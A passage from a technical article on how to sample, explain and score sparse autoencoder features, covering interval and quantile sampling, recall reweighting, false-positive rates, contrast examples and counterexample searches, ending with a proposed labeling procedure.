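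The interval sample shows both themes in order of strength, so the explainer could write "strongly on kind A, weakly on kind B". A scorer who then predicted 6 for kind A and 2 for kind B would reach a correlation of 0.90 with the feature's activations over the whole corpus, compared with 0.83 for "kind A or B" and 0.52 for "kind A". The explainer can't see that B texts outnumber A texts by 17 to 1 among the active texts, because its sample is split about evenly. Printing the number of active texts beside each slice would solve this with almost no extra work.

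### Why interval samples need reweighting

An interval sample is good for writing an explanation but misleading for scoring one. "Kind A" would fit about eight of the 16 texts above, which suggests a recall of 52% instead of 5.6%. To correct for this, we have to weight each slice by its share of the active texts:

$$\text{recall}=\sum_k \frac{N_k}{N}\,r_k$$

Here *N*ₖ is the number of active texts in slice *k*, and *r*ₖ is the share of them that the explanation covers. The weights differ enormously:

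| Activation | Active texts | Texts that each draw represents | Share that are A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 6,827 | 3,413 | under 0.001% |
| 2 to 3 | 6,828 | 3,414 | 0.02% |
| 3 to 4 | 2,739 | 1,370 | 0.8% |
| 4 to 5 | 564 | 282 | 24% |
| 5 to 6 | 367 | 184 | 93% |
| 6 to 7 | 342 | 171 | 99.8% |
| 7 to 8 | 136 | 68 | 100% |
| 8 to 9 | 21 | 11 | 100% |

Reweighting gives the right answer on average, but it wastes much of the sample. If an explanation were equally likely to fail at any activation level, the 16 reweighted texts would be about as informative as six random ones. Random or quantile samples are therefore better for estimating overall recall, while interval samples are better for comparing strong activations with weak ones.

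The problem gets much worse when the score also has to cover inactive inputs. Bricken and colleagues had this problem in 2023, when they used Claude 2 to explain and score features automatically. The explainer saw 49 examples, each marked with the interval it came from. Ten were from the top interval, two from each of 12 lower ones, and five were random. The other ten showed the feature's most activating tokens in different contexts, such as ordinary uses of "the" for a feature that activates on "the" in machine-learning text.

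Claude then predicted activations for 60 new excerpts of nine tokens each. Thirty came from the intervals (six from the top one and two from each of the others), ten were random, and twenty showed the top tokens in other contexts. The researchers shuffled the excerpts and removed the interval labels. SAE features scored much higher than neurons on the main measure, the rank correlation between predicted and true activations.

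Only ten of the 60 excerpts were random, so this score doesn't describe ordinary text. Bricken and colleagues therefore also calculated a corrected version, which they called importance scoring. A token from a random excerpt gets a weight of 1. A token from interval *k* gets

$$w_k = d\,p_k$$

where *d* is the share of all tokens on which the feature is active, and *p*ₖ is the share of its activations that fall in that interval. The tokens shown out of context get the same weight as the top interval.

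The correction is sound in principle but of little use in practice. SAE features are commonly active on only one token in 1,000. For such a feature, the 90 random tokens have a total weight of 90, and the other 450 have a total weight of less than 0.45. The score therefore depends almost entirely on tokens where the feature is almost never active. An explanation can do well by predicting zero almost everywhere, and a few false positives can ruin a good explanation's score. Bricken and colleagues found that this favoured overly restrictive explanations, which describe what the feature doesn't respond to. Many SAE features ended up with corrected scores close to zero. Neurons' scores fell less, probably because neurons are active on far more of the random tokens.

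It seems better to avoid a single score and to measure two things separately: the explanation's recall *R* on active texts, and its false-positive rate *F*, the share of inactive texts that it wrongly covers. If *d* is now the share of texts that activate the feature, precision follows from

$$\text{precision}=\frac{dR}{dR+(1-d)F}$$

The formula also shows that a small test establishes little about precision. Suppose *d* is 0.001, *R* is 0.8, and the explanation covers none of 50 random inactive texts. We can then be 95% confident that *F* is below about 6%, but if *F* were 6%, precision would be only 1.3%. Estimating precision from random inactive texts therefore takes thousands of them.

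### What researchers do now

Some current pipelines combine top examples with stratified ones. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the explainer up to ten top-activating examples and five from each quartile of the active inputs. For the invented feature, this would give about 11 A texts and 19 B texts, so the sample would always include the strong theme and plenty of examples of the weak one.

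The same study tests its explanations on different articles from those used to write them. It sets the quartile boundaries on the articles used for explaining, then tests each explanation on up to 50 active examples from across those quartiles and 50 random inactive ones. A harder version replaces the random texts with up to 50 that don't activate the feature being tested but do activate another feature with a similar output direction. One language model writes the explanations and another scores them, then the two swap roles.

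*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses quantiles alone. It helps researchers find faulty explanations of the 16,384 features in an SAE for Gemma 2 9B. For each feature, it divides the activating examples into four quantiles and draws five from each. On the invented feature, this would again give about one A text among the 20 examples, with a 28% chance of none. The examples come from Neuronpedia, so they can represent the feature's whole range only as well as Neuronpedia's stored examples do.

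Kim and colleagues treat agreement among three explanations as a sign of reliability, but only one, by Llama 3.1 70B, is based on the stratified examples. The other two are Neuronpedia's own explanations, which GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote from differently chosen inputs. When the explanations disagree, the cause could be the difference in models or in examples. A person then inspects the stratified examples and decides whether the explanations missed a pattern in the wording, missed a pattern in the context, or had no pattern to find. The buffer feature, whose explanation overlooked the letters "buff", would belong in the first group.

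Testing a label on examples from across the activation range can also show that it fits only the strongest activations. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall et al., 2026) sorts documents into quantile bins by the feature's highest activation in each, and adds a bin of inactive documents. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite writes a description of the feature in at most 20 words from ten documents. It then reads 50 documents and uses the description to predict which bin each one came from. The score is the rank correlation between the predicted and true bins.

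Suppose the 50 documents were ten from each quartile of the invented feature's activations and ten on which it was inactive. About two documents in the top quartile would be A texts. A scorer who applied "kind A" would put those two in the top bin and call the other 48 inactive, giving the description a score of 0.29. The description "kind A or B" would score 0.71, and "strongly on kind A, weakly on kind B" about 0.74. Dugan and colleagues keep only features that score at least 0.7, so they would reject this feature if it were described as "kind A" but keep it under either of the other descriptions.

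They use the surviving features to detect AI-written text. With SAEs fine-tuned on the task's data, dropping the low-scoring features barely hurt detection. On one test with unfamiliar data, the chance of ranking an AI-written text above a human one fell from 95.9% to 95.3%. With the original SAEs, it fell from 94.2% to 88.2%, so in those SAEs the features with poor descriptions had carried useful information.

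Their prompt highlights a token only if its activation is above 10% of the feature's overall maximum, which could undo some of the benefit of stratifying. If peak activations across 10,000 active documents followed an exponential distribution, about 62% of the documents would peak below that threshold. The explainer would see those documents with no token highlighted and would have to guess what activated the feature. *SAEVerbalizer* avoids this by setting the threshold at 60% of each excerpt's own maximum.

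### When the weaker examples have little in common

Showing the explainer a wider range of examples can make its explanation too vague, as happened with the food feature that Llama described in terms of prepositions and articles. A better explainer would fix some of these cases, but not those where the weak examples have nothing in common.

*Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) tested this without using written explanations. A person or a language model sees five short texts, four of which activate a feature, and has to pick out the intruder that doesn't. All four activating texts come from the same decile, so the researchers can report accuracy for each decile. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

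On 105 features, people picked the intruder 64% of the time overall and 78% of the time in the highest deciles. Accuracy was up to 20 points lower in the weakest decile than in the strongest, but still well above chance. For the features with the highest overall accuracy, it stayed above 75% even in the weakest decile. So many weak activations share something recognisable, though less than strong ones do. The participants were the researchers themselves, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for the same features correlated with theirs at 0.83.

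In a second experiment, on 3,700 features, all five texts activated the feature, but one came from a different activation decile than the other four. If a feature meant the same thing at every strength, nobody could pick out that text more often than chance. Llama 3.1 70B picked it out 51% of the time when four texts came from the top decile and one from the bottom. When most of the texts came from a low decile, Llama did no better than chance. It was right only about 13% of the time when the odd one out was a strongly activating text among weakly activating ones.

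The invented feature would produce the opposite result. Four texts from its bottom decile would all be B, and a text from the top decile would have a 55% chance of being A, so it would often stand out. Someone who recognised the two kinds would be right about 64% of the time. With four texts from the top decile and one from the bottom, the four would usually be a mixture of A and B, and accuracy would fall to about 32%.

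The real features' strong examples therefore probably resemble each other, while their weak ones typically vary rather than share a single second theme. That would make a strong example among weak ones look like the most typical of the five. These are averages, and individual features could still behave like the invented one. But if weak examples do usually vary, an explainer given more examples from the bottom deciles will often find no short phrase that covers them.

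### A separate explanation for each range

If one phrase can't describe a feature across its whole activation range, several phrases might. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) applied this idea to vision models in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*. An older method searches for a logical combination of concepts, such as "cat OR dog", that matches the images where a neuron is most active. La Rosa and colleagues group the neuron's activations into ranges and search for a separate combination for each range. For the invented feature, this would ideally give "kind B" below about 4.75 and "kind A" above.

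The method did poorly in later tests by Oikarinen and colleagues, but their 2025 preprint allows a fairer comparison than the one with its best competitors. They ran the same code with one range, which reproduces the older method, and with five. These were the average correlations with the neurons' activations:

| Version | ResNet-50 | ViT-B-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest activations only, three concepts | 0.140 | 0.047 |
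| Five ranges, three concepts each | 0.151 | 0.057 |
| Five ranges, one concept each | 0.099 | 0.053 |

Covering the whole range added only about 0.01, even though the explanations became five times as long. This disappointing result is stronger evidence about this version of the method than about the idea. The method's fixed list of concepts limited all three versions. The researchers also had to adapt the code to the ViT-B-16 neurons, which produce one number per image instead of the map of activations the method was designed to use. A language model writing one phrase for each range would have neither limitation.

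Separate explanations for different activation ranges make a feature's labels harder to use. To interpret an activation of 3, a reader has to look up the explanation for that range, and a search by name across a million features has to cover several names per feature.

### Contrast and counterexamples

Stratified sampling covers only active inputs, so it can't show an explainer which inputs don't activate the feature. For the "don't stop" feature, a few texts that contain "stop" but don't activate it would show that the word alone isn't enough.

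In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) measured how much such contrast helps with image features. They chose 1,000 SAE features for each of eight combinations of dataset and vision model. For every feature, they found five pairs of images that the vision model represented similarly but that activated the feature very differently. GPT-5.6 Terra received example images for the feature and had to pick which image in each pair activated it more, a task where guessing would be right half the time.

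| Dataset (DINOv3 vision model) | Top examples | Top and lowest examples |
|---|---|---|
| NABirds | 66.3% | 73.0% |
| CUB (birds) | 64.3% | 70.3% |
| Cars | 67.4% | 73.2% |
| ImageNet | 74.7% | 76.9% |

Adding the images with the lowest activations helped in all eight combinations, by 1.7 to 6.9 points. The gains were largest for birds and cars, where many images are nearly alike and small details matter. When GPT-5.6 Terra had to write a description and then use only that, accuracy on 200 bird features rose from 62.9% to 67.3%.

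These results show that knowing what a feature ignores can help more than seeing more of its strongest examples. They don't show that weak activations help, because the feature is essentially absent from the lowest-activating images. The test pairs also contrast a strongly activating image with one at no more than 15% of its activation, so they provide little evidence about the middle of the range.

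Gu and colleagues also changed the feature's activation inside the model and turned the result back into an image. In one case, the highest- and lowest-activating examples suggested that the feature represented pale tail feathers, but they were also consistent with the bird's pose or flight. Raising the activation made the tail whiter, which confirmed the pale-feather explanation. Adding such images improved accuracy in seven of the eight combinations, usually by one or two points.

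An explainer can also look for counterexamples deliberately. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* with features that seemed to represent reasoning. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they picked the 100 features whose activations differed most between step-by-step solutions and ordinary text. They then inserted a few of each feature's most activating tokens into ordinary text. Between 45% and 90% of the features responded noticeably, so these features appeared to be detecting words such as "wait" or "let" rather than reasoning.

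For each of 248 features that didn't respond to inserted tokens, Gemini 3 Pro proposed what the feature might detect and wrote two kinds of test text. The first kind contained the suspected pattern but no reasoning, such as a complaint about a noisy coffee machine in the style of someone thinking aloud. It counted as a false positive if it reached half of the feature's highest activation on the reasoning texts. The second kind paraphrased a strongly activating text, keeping its reasoning but changing its style. It counted as a false negative if the activation fell below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three false positives and three false negatives.

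None of the 248 features qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to stock openings like "Let's break down" or to the formal phrasing of exam questions. A reader of their top examples would have seen only reasoning, and random ordinary text would rarely have contained these phrases without reasoning.

However, the test was very strict, because a handful of exceptions is enough to fail a feature. Few features of any kind would pass after a capable model had searched for exceptions for ten rounds. Failing the test shows that "reasoning" isn't an exact description of a feature, but not how often the description fails in ordinary use. Ma and colleagues also point out that reasoning could be spread over many features, or mixed with stylistic cues within a single feature.

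The test also revealed almost nothing about weaker activations, because it counted a text between 5% and 50% of the maximum as neither kind of error. For the invented feature, half the maximum is 4.6, and only about one B text in 200 reaches it. Someone searching with this threshold would probably conclude that the feature doesn't respond to B texts. To check a label over the whole range, the method would need to count any activation as a response, or at least record how strong each one was.

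### Text that the corpus doesn't contain

No sampling method can recover a kind of text that the corpus lacks, which is a real risk with small corpora. Van der Ben and colleagues used 10,000 excerpts from each source. If a feature also responds to something that appears in one excerpt in 100,000, a corpus of that size has a 90% chance of containing no example of it, and the quantiles will look complete without it. The remedies are a larger corpus, a second corpus of a different kind, or new texts written to test the explanation.

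Repeating the draw is worthwhile even with a good corpus. In the smaller model studied, the choice of examples accounted for 59% of the variation in simulation scores, and the type of SAE for less than 7%. Detection scores changed little when an explanation was reworded, with a consistency of 0.82 for one model and 0.93 for the other. Fuzzing scores were much less stable, at 0.24 and 0.27, so detection is the safer choice for comparing explanations.

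### A workable procedure

Nobody has tested all of these measures together. Based on the evidence for each, a reasonable way to label a feature would be:

1. Collect activations from at least two corpora, and set aside some documents from each for testing.
2. Show the explainer ten top-activating examples and five from each quartile, with their activations and the number of active inputs in each part of the range. Highlight tokens relative to each excerpt's own maximum.
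3. Add about ten inactive texts that resemble the active ones. They could contain the same key words or activate a neighbouring feature.
4. Let the explainer give more than one theme, and ask it to say which activations are strong and which are weak.
5. Test the explanation on the documents set aside, using the same quartile boundaries. Include random inactive texts and similar inactive texts, and keep their results apart.
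6. Report recall for the strongest examples and for each quartile, the false-positive rate on both kinds of inactive text, and how often the feature is active. Repeat the test with a new draw and report how much the figures change.

Each quartile needs enough texts to estimate recall precisely. If 10 of 12 texts in a quartile fit the explanation, its recall there could be from about 55% to 95%. With 40 of 50, the range narrows to 67–89%. Detection with 50 texts per quartile and 100 inactive texts would take up to 48,000 prompt tokens per feature, at the rate EleutherAI measured. That is too many for every feature in a large SAE, but practical for the few that someone intends to rely on.

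For "kind A", the report would give a recall of 100% for the strongest 20 texts, 22% for the top quartile and almost zero for the other three quartiles. Anyone who saw the four quartile figures would not use the label for the whole feature. Listing the strongest texts separately is useful because the top-quartile figure alone would not show that the label fits all 20 of them.

Labeling only the strong activations is enough for steering, or for a monitor that ignores everything below a threshold. It may also be the only honest option when people and models can find nothing in common among the weaker examples. The label should then state the threshold, how well the label fits above it, and how much of the feature lies below it. For the invented feature, the label could read: "Kind A at activations above 5. Fits 97% of texts in that range, which holds 5% of active texts and 12% of total activation.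 Weaker activations are mostly kind B."
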